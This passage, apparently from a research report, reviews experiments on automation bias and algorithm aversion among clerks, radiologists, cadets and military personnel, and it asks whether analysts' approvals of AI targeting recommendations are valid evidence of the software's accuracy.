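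Both kinds occur in medicine. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in medicine, describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. Rosbach and colleagues cite a pooled estimate from several medical specialties that faulty decision-support software raises the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

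Researchers used to associate automation bias mainly with people handling several tasks at once, such as pilots. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review, also found it in people doing a single task. These tasks typically involved diagnosis, and checking the software's answer took a lot of mental work. Few of the reviewed studies reported whether the effect was statistically significant against a control group, so the review is better evidence of where the bias occurs than of how large it is.

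Targeting software saves an analyst less time when its labels are hard to check. To verify a "launcher" label properly, she might have to open older images of the site, look at data from another sensor and consider what other objects have that outline. If this takes as long as identifying the object from scratch, the software saves her time on that object only if she skips part of the check.

Lyell and Coiera attribute automation bias to mental load, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested clinical software that warns of prescribing errors, and found both omission and commission errors in simple and complex tasks, with or without interruptions. Correct warnings also greatly reduced prescribing errors, so switching the software off would have lost that benefit.

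### Effort, trust and rare errors

Accepting an answer usually takes less work than rejecting it. An analyst can approve a recommendation with a click, while a rejection may require a reason, another identification or a conversation with whoever is waiting for the target. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues give four principles that explain the clerks' missed errors. The first is that people try to save mental effort. People also rely on rules of thumb, let trust in a source override their reasoning, and expect a system to follow some logic. An analyst who sees a box around something unremarkable may therefore assume that the model has detected a detail she cannot see. Sometimes she will be right, as when Google's early Maven models found vehicles that expert labellers had missed.

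Attention also falls when errors are rare. According to research reviewed in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, people can't watch efficiently for hours for something that seldom happens, and they get worse at detecting infrequent signals over time. Reliable automation also makes people overconfident. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more of a system's failures when it failed more often, but still fewer than people who did the job by hand.

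More accurate software can therefore leave more errors in the record. Suppose software makes 100 wrong recommendations in every 1,000, and an analyst approves 30 of them. Developers then halve the number of wrong recommendations to 50. The analyst now meets errors half as often, pays less attention and misses 70% of them, so she approves 35. The number of approved errors rises whenever the share she misses grows by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks. If the developers cut the errors to 20, she could approve at most 20, fewer than the original 30. But her approvals would still be weaker evidence about each target than they were when the software was worse, and a developer who used them to compare the two versions would be relying on checks that missed a different share of errors in each.

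### Checking supposed AI answers

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested several of these explanations on 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a statement about greenhouse gas emissions, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". The worker checked the statement against the table and marked it correct or incorrect. ("Scope 3" covers indirect emissions along a company's supply chain.) The researchers had written all the supposed AI answers, so they knew which were wrong and why.

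Each worker checked ten tables. Half of the workers saw only correct answers in the first three tables, and the other half saw only wrong ones. The researchers then scored everyone on the remaining seven, four of which had wrong answers. They also randomly chose half of the workers to supply the correct value whenever they rejected an answer, and offered half of the workers a bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth.

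The workers caught 82% of the errors in which the answer had a wrong digit and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Harris's distinction between mechanical items and items that need judgement also holds here, although the work was done in a different century and the answers supposedly came from a machine.

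The workers did not reliably recognise correct answers either. One correct answer looked wrong to anyone who did not know the two methods of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of the workers handled it correctly. Trained verifiers at the statistical agencies almost never changed a correct code to a wrong one, so their objections were strong evidence of an error. An objection from someone who doesn't understand the material is much weaker evidence.

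Workers who had to correct each answer they rejected made fewer rejections. They accepted more wrong answers but also rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was no different after adjustment for other factors. The extra work seems to have discouraged both justified and unjustified rejections. Targeting software that required a written reason for rejections but not for approvals could raise the agreement rate in the same way. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the answers and another correct the rejected ones.

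The bonus of 0.75 pounds for the top 10% of workers had no consistent effect, perhaps because it was too small or seemed out of reach, or because the workers were already trying hard. Whether the first three answers were right or wrong also made no difference, so a few early mistakes apparently did not make people more careful, at least in a task this short. The workers spent about 55 seconds on a table whether the supposed AI answer was right or wrong, so a log of review times would not have helped identify the wrong answers.

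About 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with less favourable attitudes caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more right answers. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so another trait that sceptics share, such as a habit of checking, could account for some of the difference.

Every worker saw a suggested answer on every screen, so the study can't separate the effect of seeing a suggestion from the difficulty of the task. Workers who missed 69% of the rule errors might have copied the same wrong figures from the tables if they had worked alone. In that case, the errors would have come from ignorance of the rules, and hiding the suggestion would not have prevented them.

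### Experiments that hide or delay the suggestion

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 169 psychology students to classify 60 images of fictitious tissue by whether most of the cells were dark or light. About half of the students also saw a label from a supposed AI system. The label was right on 50 images and wrong on the other ten, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Students who saw the label misclassified an average of 2.21 of those ten images, about three times the average of 0.69 among students who didn't, even though the rule was simple and the cells were plainly visible.

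In a further experiment, the software stopped making suggestions partway through, and participants who had worked with it kept making the same mistakes. An analyst who has used the software for months may already have learned its errors, so hiding the recommendation from her may not produce independent labels.

Radiologists are closer to imagery analysts than students are, since radiologists and analysts are both trained to find small signs in complicated pictures. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) varied when 19 veterinary radiologists saw a diagnostic model's output. The radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided for each whether any of 33 conditions was present. Eleven saw the model's output from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional answer first, then saw the output and could change their answer.

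When the model flagged a condition, the radiologists who saw the flag at once reported the condition in 71% of cases, compared with 65% for those who had answered first. With so few participants, this modest gap could be partly chance. Comparing conditions near the flag's threshold gives clearer evidence. The model displayed a red flag when its confidence score was at least 0.6, so conditions that scored just above 0.6 had much the same evidence behind them as those that scored just below. Radiologists who saw the output at once reported 20% of the conditions just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% for those who had answered first. The bigger jump in the first group is hard to explain except by the flag.

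Radiologists who saw the flag at once were more often right when the model was right, and more often wrong when it was wrong. On the conditions that experts seldom dispute, they were right 96% of the time when the model was right, against 94% for those who gave a provisional answer first. When the model was wrong, they were right 62% of the time, against 66%. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%, and so was the time per case. But the provisional answers are far more useful to a developer who wants to know how good the model is, because the radiologists gave them before the model could influence them.

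The radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, equal to about 5% of those that disagreed with the model. People can evidently anchor on their own first answer as well. Fogliato and colleagues also found that radiologists who answered first considered the model's advice less useful.

Experience offers some protection against automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without software that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). The software marked a harmless feature on some scans. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

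| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no software | Same scans, harmless feature marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The brain-scan figures show the effect of adding a false mark, because the same readers judged the same scans without it. Each figure is based on only 30 readings. In the mammography study, readers always saw a suggestion, so the drop combines the harm from a wrong suggestion with the loss of help from a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice because the software was simulated. The very experienced radiologists still did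 much worse with wrong suggestions than with right ones, so seniority alone does not guarantee an independent reading.

A newer study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to the clerks' situation because its radiologists were checking a finished reading. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms on which a first reader, either another radiologist or a commercial AI system, had already boxed anything suspicious. Of 446 wrong first readings, they left 233 (52%) wrong. They also changed 68 of 1,314 right readings (5%) to wrong ones. These proportions are very similar to the clerks', although the reviewers were doctors looking for cancer.

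The second readers were more critical of the AI system's readings than of their colleagues'. Among first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the reading came from the AI system. Telling the second readers who or what had made the first reading raised their rate of corrections from 13.6% to 19.1%. A half-hour briefing on the system's accuracy and common failures may explain why they questioned it more. However, in 13 cases they dismissed a cancer that the system had correctly marked. Reviewers can defer to a visible answer from a person as well as from a machine, and an informed reviewer may defer less to a machine than to a colleague.

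Software can greatly improve reviewers' decisions while making those decisions poor evidence about the software's accuracy. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the software in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and 76% of those where it raised a false alarm. Yet a standard measure of their accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%, rose from 68.9% to 90.0%. A hospital would be right to adopt such a system, but it shouldn't check the system against the assisted readings, because they would repeat most of its mistakes.

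### From clerks and doctors to targeting analysts

Identifying an object from overhead imagery takes judgement, and people at every skill level have had trouble checking answers that depend on judgement. This is the best reason to expect the findings to apply to analysts, but the size of the effect is much harder to predict.

Training should help. Crowd workers who had just learned the rules for emissions data are a poor stand-in for an analyst who has studied missile launchers for ten years. In both of the radiology studies in the table, wrong suggestions influenced experienced readers less, and the more experienced pathologists also relied less on the software. But an analyst who knows what a launcher looks like may not know when a particular model mistakes something else for one. The second readers of mammograms had been briefed on the AI system's weaknesses, and the soldiers who noticed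 that a Maven algorithm did worse as the weather changed had discovered one of its weaknesses themselves. An experienced analyst who has just received a new version of the model doesn't yet know its weaknesses.

The stakes could also make analysts more careful. Fogliato and colleagues found that timing had almost no effect for conditions that needed immediate care. Veterinary radiologists reported 67% of those the model flagged when they saw the flag at once and 65% when they answered first. For less urgent conditions, the figures were 76% and 65%. No animal's treatment depended on the experiment, so real consequences could have a larger effect. In targeting, though, the stakes could instead make analysts more likely to approve errors, because they may be more afraid of missing a launcher that is about to fire than of approving a tanker by mistake.

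Other differences suggest that the experiments understate the problem. Four of the seven scored answers in the emissions study were wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the mammography study. Reviewers who see errors that often have good reason to stay alert. They would have less reason with operational software that is right 95% of the time. Analysts may also use such software for months, while most of these experiments involved a few dozen cases. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports that automation bias is especially strong in ambiguous or rare cases, under time pressure, and when the interface encourages people to accept by default. An analyst with 72 seconds for a blurred image could easily face both ambiguity and time pressure, and the design of the screen determines whether she is also encouraged to accept by default.

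An analyst's confidence would not show whether she had reached her own judgment. The pathologists who felt more confident while using the software relied on it more, and *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes ophthalmology cases in which clinicians became more confident even as a chatbot led them from a right answer to a wrong one. Telling analysts to check more carefully may not solve the problem. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concludes that the remedies tested so far, including those aimed at checking, have had little success.

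Figures from a census office or a hospital can't replace measuring the analysts themselves. Without that measurement, a programme manager would be safer assuming that the analysts approve about half of the software's wrong identifications than that they catch nearly all of them.

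## Experiments on identifying military targets with machine advice

An analyst who helps decide whether to kill someone might check a machine's recommendation more carefully than a census clerk or radiologist would, or distrust it more. Several recent studies have asked people to tell enemies from civilians or friendly forces, or to approve strikes, with advice from a machine, and their results conflict. In one pair of experiments, people usually changed their judgement when a robot's advice contradicted it, even though the advice was random. In another pair, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from software than when it came from an officer.

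### When people cannot check the advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had participants play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a checkmark for enemies and four with a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

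The robot said it could process such images but might make mistakes, and told participants that the decisions were theirs. It did not actually process the images, but agreed with the participant in half of the rounds and disagreed in the rest, regardless of the correct answer, so its advice was right about half the time. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so that never firing was not a safe choice.

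| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 US adults, online |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| First answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| First answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

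In the first experiment, final answers matched the robot's advice in 98.8% of the rounds where it agreed with the participant's first answer and 58.3% of the rounds where it disagreed. The robot agreed in half of the rounds, so the overall match rate was about 79%. In the second experiment it was about 83%. A tester who used the final answers as labels would have measured the robot's accuracy at 79% or 83%, when its real accuracy was no better than chance. With the first answers as labels, which participants gave before they heard the advice, the tester would have measured 50%.

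The figures from the first experiment also allow a rough estimate of what an approval was worth. Let *a* be the share of right first answers that participants reversed when the robot disagreed, and *b* the share of wrong ones. If first answers were as accurate in those rounds as in the rest, which random advice makes likely, then all reversals and all right final answers give two equations:

0.721*a* + 0.279*b* = 0.583

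0.721(1 − *a*) + 0.279*b* = 0.538

The solution is *a* = 0.53 and *b* = 0.72. When the robot disagreed with them, participants gave up about half of their right answers and nearly three quarters of their wrong ones, so they were still using some judgement of their own. Across all rounds, their final answers matched the robot's advice 91% of the time when the advice was right and 66% of the time when it was wrong. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, close to the census verifiers' lowest ratio. The participants' first answers were moderately good evidence, with a ratio of 0.721/0.279, or about 2.6, but hearing the advice made their answers weak evidence.

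Across all rounds, their accuracy fell by about nine percentage points, to 63%. This drop was smaller than a reader might infer from the table because accuracy stayed at about 72% in the rounds where the robot agreed.

In the first experiment, participants rated their confidence in their first answers at 55 out of 100 on average. Initial confidence was 49 among those who later reversed an answer and 66 among those who kept theirs when the robot disagreed. After a reversal, confidence in the new answer was 48, so people had adopted the robot's answer without becoming more confident. When the robot agreed, confidence rose by 16 points, although its agreement was as random as its disagreement.

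The robot's appearance made little difference to how often participants deferred to it. In the first experiment, participants deferred as much to a projected image of a humanoid robot as to a life-sized one standing two metres away. In the second, participants reversed 68% of their answers when an animated humanoid disagreed and 65% when a plain machine disagreed in a text box, which is much closer to the label on an analyst's screen.

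Beliefs about the robot's ability mattered more. People who considered it intelligent reversed their answers more often, and in the second experiment participants rated its skill at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Given those beliefs, it was reasonable for participants with a hazy memory to follow a robot that seemed to remember better. They were wrong about the robot, but they couldn't learn this during the experiment because the researchers never revealed which answers were right.

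The task also differed from imagery analysis because it tested memory. Once the symbol had disappeared, participants could not recover it by studying the photograph, whereas an analyst can zoom in or open last month's image of the same site. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task bears no resemblance to real threat detection, and they recommend repeating the work with military or police personnel. Their experiments are good evidence of what happens when an uncertain person cannot check a machine's confident advice, but poor evidence of how often analysts are in that position.

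### When people can look for themselves

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; final journal version 2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft from photographs that contained the evidence needed to do so. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge, using a few set features, whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and trained and others as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

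Participants changed 23% of their answers after advice. This figure is not directly comparable with the 58% and 67% that Holbrook and colleagues found, because it is a share of all rounds with advice, including those in which the advice confirmed the first answer. Advice that is right at random should contradict the first answer about half the time. If few people dropped an answer that the advice had just confirmed, they gave way in roughly 46% of disagreements, which makes the gap between the two studies fairly small.

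Familiarity with AI affected how often people followed its advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching answers was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% in the middle of the range and dropped to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. These figures count switches from right to wrong the same as switches from wrong to right, so they don't show which people the advice helped.

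The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues separates the two kinds of switch. In May 2025, it gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army's officer academy. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. The main analysis covers the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, in which participants could check the advice by comparing the picture with a guide to wing and tail shapes. The researchers counted following wrong advice as automation bias and failing to follow right advice as algorithm aversion.

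| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Automation bias, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Automation bias when the advice was wrong, adjusted for other differences | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Algorithm aversion, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The adjusted figures better show the size of the effect, because nobody can follow wrong advice in a trial where the advice is right. Even 18.2% is low compared with the results for clerks and radiologists, partly because the count includes only people who changed their answer. A participant who had already mistaken an enemy aircraft for a friendly one was not counted if the advice repeated the mistake. If cadets did as well in these rounds as in practice, 23% of their first answers would already have matched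 the wrong advice. Adding the 8% who switched gives about 31% who ended up agreeing with it. A developer who uses approvals as labels would get the same false approval from those who switched and those who already agreed.

The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more likely to discount right advice than to follow wrong advice. The percentages are shares of 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for the public, roughly the number of easy rounds with algorithmic advice that each group completed, and the advice was right in only about half of those rounds. If cadets refused right advice in 44% of all their trials, they refused it nearly nine times in ten when it was given, which is hard to believe of people who were mostly good at the task. The count seems to include everyone who started with the right answer and kept it. Kahn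 and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. The study therefore provides very little evidence about algorithm aversion, though it provides a good deal about automation bias among cadets.

Its evidence on training is suggestive. Cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were more sceptical of it. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while the public leaned the other way. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in ordinary life, where testing usually indicates quality. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated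 to whether the advice was right. The cadets were judging the source, and even a good judgement of the source does not show whether a particular aircraft is hostile.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Only 45% of the cadets the course director invited completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit, and those who volunteered may be more careful than those who didn't. The public answered in 2022, before chatbots were widely used, and the cadets answered in 2025. The cadets were 72% male and the public sample was 43% male, although the adjusted figures account for sex. None of the cadets was a working imagery analyst. The researchers do not claim to have shown that West Point's training caused the difference.

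Officer cadets in Australia seem to have deferred even less. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), an Australian Army study, had them operate a simulated remote gun. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached a friendly patrol and produced either a weapon or a harmless object such as a phone or camera. The cadet moved a crosshair and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried a text label like those that image-recognition software adds, which could be right or wrong, and others had no label.

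In the first round, 54 cadets made the right decision 78.6% of the time with a right label, 78.2% with no label and 75.9% with a wrong label. The researchers suspected that the clips were too easy, so they darkened and blurred them for a second round with 27 new cadets, who made the right decision 69.4% of the time with a right label, 66.7% with no label and 72.2% with a wrong label. None of the differences between labels was statistically significant.

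With so few people, the study can rule out only large effects. If each cadet saw equal numbers of clips with right, wrong and no labels, a rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points for the difference between right and wrong labels in the clear clips, and about twelve in the blurred ones. The study can therefore exclude a drop close to the large one that Holbrook and colleagues found, but not a drop of five points, which would matter in a campaign with thousands of strikes. In the blurred clips, cadets reported in 45% of responses after a wrong label that it had had a negative effect on their decision.

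Many of the Australian cadets reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing a mistake, and half of the labels were wrong. They also complained that the clips were slow and lacked urgency, which gave them plenty of time to judge the scene for themselves.

### When the decision is whether to strike

The largest study of military personnel found an aversion to machine advice. In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky closely replicated the screen and functions of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to a University of Haifa project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, decision-makers might defer to AI intelligence because it seems objective and efficient, or rely more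 on human analysts because they worry about the limits of AI and about who would be accountable for its errors.

The results fitted the second possibility. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was especially large when the strike was likely to cause a lot of civilian harm. The paper reports no evidence of automation bias. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls the evidence for algorithm aversion strong.

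These results deserve at least as much weight as those of Holbrook and colleagues, because the sample is several times larger, the participants come from a military that has used such systems in war, and the screen resembled a real one. Shereshevsky also fairly complains that legal and ethical scholars often assume commanders will rubber-stamp whatever a machine proposes, frequently without evidence from targeting. Research on other high-risk decisions has often found people reluctant to rely on machines. He describes his own work as a single study with clear limitations.

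In the second experiment, the software explained its recommendations. The gap between software and human officers disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, according to the abstract. A commenter on Schneier on Security describes the added information as three points of source data for each scenario.

An explanation can raise approval by giving an analyst something to check, so that she approves more of the correct recommendations and catches more of the wrong ones. It can also raise approval by making every recommendation look better supported. If explanations raised approval from 60% to 75% for correct and wrong recommendations alike, aversion would have fallen, but an approval would still be no evidence that a recommendation was correct. Kahn and colleagues, summarising a review of the field, warn that explanations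 which are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. To find out which effect explanations have in targeting, researchers would have to attach them to both correct and wrong recommendations and compare the approval rates.

The comparison between software and officers is also limited, because it measures only how participants treated one source relative to the other. If they approved 90% of strikes based on an officer's intelligence and 80% of those based on the software's, they would have shown aversion to the software but might still have approved most of its bad recommendations. The radiologists in the mammography study by Sossavi and colleagues likewise questioned the AI system more than they questioned their colleagues, yet left about half of all wrong first readings uncorrected. So the finding that officers do not favour a machine over a human is compatible with a good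 deal of deference to both.

Calling the gap "aversion" also assumes that the software deserved as much trust as the officers. If a system makes more mistakes than a trained officer, approving fewer of its targets is prudent.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Decision | Could participants check the advice? | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students and 423 online adults | Enemy or civilian, then fire or withdraw | No | Answers before and after random advice |
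| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Own or enemy aircraft | Yes, in the easy rounds | Answers before and after right or wrong advice |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 officer cadets | Shoot or hold fire | Yes | Accuracy with right, wrong and no labels |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Whether to approve a strike | Partly, when they received more detail | Approval of intelligence from software and from officers |

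How easily people could check the advice probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Deference was strongest where the evidence was no longer on the screen, much weaker where cadets could compare an aircraft with a guide, and too small to detect where they could watch a stranger pull out a phone. The studies differ in so many other ways that this pattern could be a coincidence, but results within two of them give the explanation some support. In the nine-country survey, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which had less time and more hidden features. In the drone task, those who deferred had been less sure of their first answers. This suggests that targeting analysts will defer more when an image is harder to read. An analyst may readily overrule the software on a clear image of a tanker but accept its recommendation on a smudge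 under a camouflage net.

The experiments also differed in feedback. The Australian cadets could see when a label was wrong, and many lost faith in the software after the first case. The drone operators never found out whether the advice was right, so they kept trusting random advice through all 12 rounds. Targeting analysts are often closer to the drone operators, because a strike may destroy the evidence of what the object was, and an analyst who approved the target may never see the damage assessment. Analysts who don't see the software's mistakes will be slow to distrust it.

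In all three studies with a known right answer, the advice was right about half the time. No armed force would knowingly field software that inaccurate. Reviewers tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so the cadets' low rates of missed errors could rise with better software.

The studies agree about stakes more than they appear to. The Israeli participants' aversion was strongest when many civilians were at risk. In both drone experiments, the odds that a participant would reverse an answer were about 1.6 times as high when the first answer was "enemy" as when it was "civilian". The odds of reversing a decision to fire were roughly twice those of reversing a decision to withdraw. Participants were thus more willing to follow a machine's advice against killing than its advice to kill. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that the same may hold in real decisions. Because a targeting recommendation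 always favours an attack, their average figures may overstate how often analysts would defer to one. This is less reassuring early in the workflow, where an approval may lead only to another drone pass and the analyst may not feel that she is deciding whether anyone dies.

Time pressure and repetition remain largely untested. The aircraft task allowed seven or ten seconds, but it was a simple comparison of shapes. The drone operators had no time limit. Participants in these three studies made ten or twelve decisions each. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that might find a hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI system that could generate fifty in a day. Nobody has yet measured how a tired officer judges the two-hundredth recommendation of the week after finding the previous 199 acceptable.

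### Why rejecting a machine's advice is not the same as checking it

Rejecting a machine's output can be as deadly as accepting it. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people after the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification failed and crews followed a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite error in 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

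An officer who is averse to machine advice and rejects many recommendations is plainly not rubber-stamping them. But the officer may be rejecting them for reasons that have nothing to do with whether they are right, so aversion is not enough to show that the approved recommendations passed a real test and that the approvals can be used as evidence.

The analyst in the earlier calculation, who defers in 90% of her reviews, approves 99% of right recommendations and 92% of wrong ones, so her approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.08. If she came to dislike the software and, for that reason alone, rejected half of the recommendations she would otherwise have approved, she would approve 49.5% of the right ones and 46% of the wrong ones. Assuming the software is right 80% of the time, her approval rate would fall from 97.6% to 48.8%, and she would look like a demanding reviewer to a supervisor. But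 the likelihood ratio would still be 1.08, and an approved target would have the same 81% chance of being real as before. A rejected target would now have a 79% chance of being real, and she would discard about 400 of every 800 real launchers the software recommended.

Aversion that depends on civilian harm is more complicated, because harm may be related to error. Suppose that half of all recommendations involve little risk to civilians and are right 90% of the time, while the other half, in crowded districts, are right 70% of the time. An officer who never examines the identification approves 90% of the first group and 40% of the second. Among the targets he approves, 84% are real, compared with 80% of all recommendations. His caution improves the list, but within each group his approval gives no information about whether a target is real, and anyone with the harm estimates could have made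 the same improvement without him. His reluctance may also be what the law requires and his commander wants, even when it gives the developer a wrong label.

Other influences on approval could have less to do with the evidence. The same reader's comment on Schneier on Security reports that participants in *Black Box Warfare* who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. A blog comment is weak support, but if the finding is right, part of the variation in approvals reflected the officers' feelings, which are not evidence of whether a building is a barracks.

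The public sample in the West Point study shows that an independent label is useful only if the person who gives it can also do the task. Participants followed wrong advice in fewer than one in five of the rounds where they received it, so their answers were largely independent of the algorithm. But they identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would give 50%. Such answers have a likelihood ratio of 0.52/0.48, or about 1.08, so they provide little evidence of what an aircraft is.

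The Australian design comes closest to testing conditional independence. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues varied the label while keeping the type of scene the same, and the cadets' accuracy on the clear clips hardly changed. Within the study's wide margins of error, the cadets' decisions could have been used to score the labels, because the cadets were fairly accurate and largely unaffected by the labels.

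*Black Box Warfare* studies what makes officers willing to act on a machine's intelligence. Its results seriously challenge the prediction that soldiers will accept whatever the screen shows, but they cannot establish how often an approved target is real. Suppose a force's approval rate fell from 95% to 70% in the month after a strike on the wrong building. Analysts might have started to examine the pictures, or they might have lost faith in the software and begun rejecting good and bad targets alike. Only checking the rejected recommendations against the truth could show which had happened.

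## When analyst and model rely on the same evidence

An analyst who never sees the recommendation may still rely on the same picture or database entry as the model. The value of her agreement then depends partly on how often that shared evidence is misleading.

### From the truth to two matching answers

Suppose an army parks a water tanker under a camouflage net that gives it the outline of a launcher. A satellite image therefore shows something shaped like a launcher. The model and an analyst each classify the object from that image, without influencing each other, and both wrongly label it a launcher.

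In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) draw such chains as networks of arrows to work out when people's opinions are independent. They rely on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things do not affect each other, any correlation between them disappears once all their common causes are known. The image, like the truth, is a common cause of the analyst's and the model's answers, so knowing the truth is not enough to make the answers conditionally independent. Someone who knows that the vehicle is a tanker can still learn something about the analyst's answer from the model's, because a wrong answer from the model suggests that the image is misleading.

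Some causes of error affect only one judge. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a bad night's sleep. A second analyst probably slept better, so comparing the two readings may expose the mistake. Cloud, decoys and outdated records affect everyone who relies on the same evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the conditions under which opinions are independent given the truth alone are "quite special and of limited real-world significance".

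To see how much this matters, suppose 10% of images are misleading, and launchers and other vehicles are equally common. The model and the analyst, working separately, each read a misleading image correctly 10% of the time and any other image correctly 90% of the time. Each is therefore right in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Half of the model's errors come from misleading images, so when the model is wrong, the analyst makes the same error 50% of the time. When the model is right, the analyst agrees with it 89% of the time.

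The analyst agrees with the model 89% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong, so her agreement is about 1.8 times as likely when it is right. If their errors were independent, the ratio would be 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6. Her agreement raises the chance that a recommended target is real from 82% to 89%, but if their errors were independent, it would raise the chance to 95%. She has never seen the recommendation, so her deference rate is zero throughout.

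### Adding more readers

The classical argument for trying to solve this by asking more analysts is a theorem by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. If each voter is more often right than wrong, and their errors are independent given the truth, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows.

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a less comforting theorem for people who share evidence and circumstances. They call a problem easy if each person has the same better-than-even chance *p* of solving it, and hard if that chance is only 1 − *p*. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of problems that are easy, which is 90% in the satellite example.

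| Number of readers | Majority right, errors independent given the truth | Majority right, everyone reads the same image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 3 | 91.4% | 87.8% |
| 11 | 99.3% | 90.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% |

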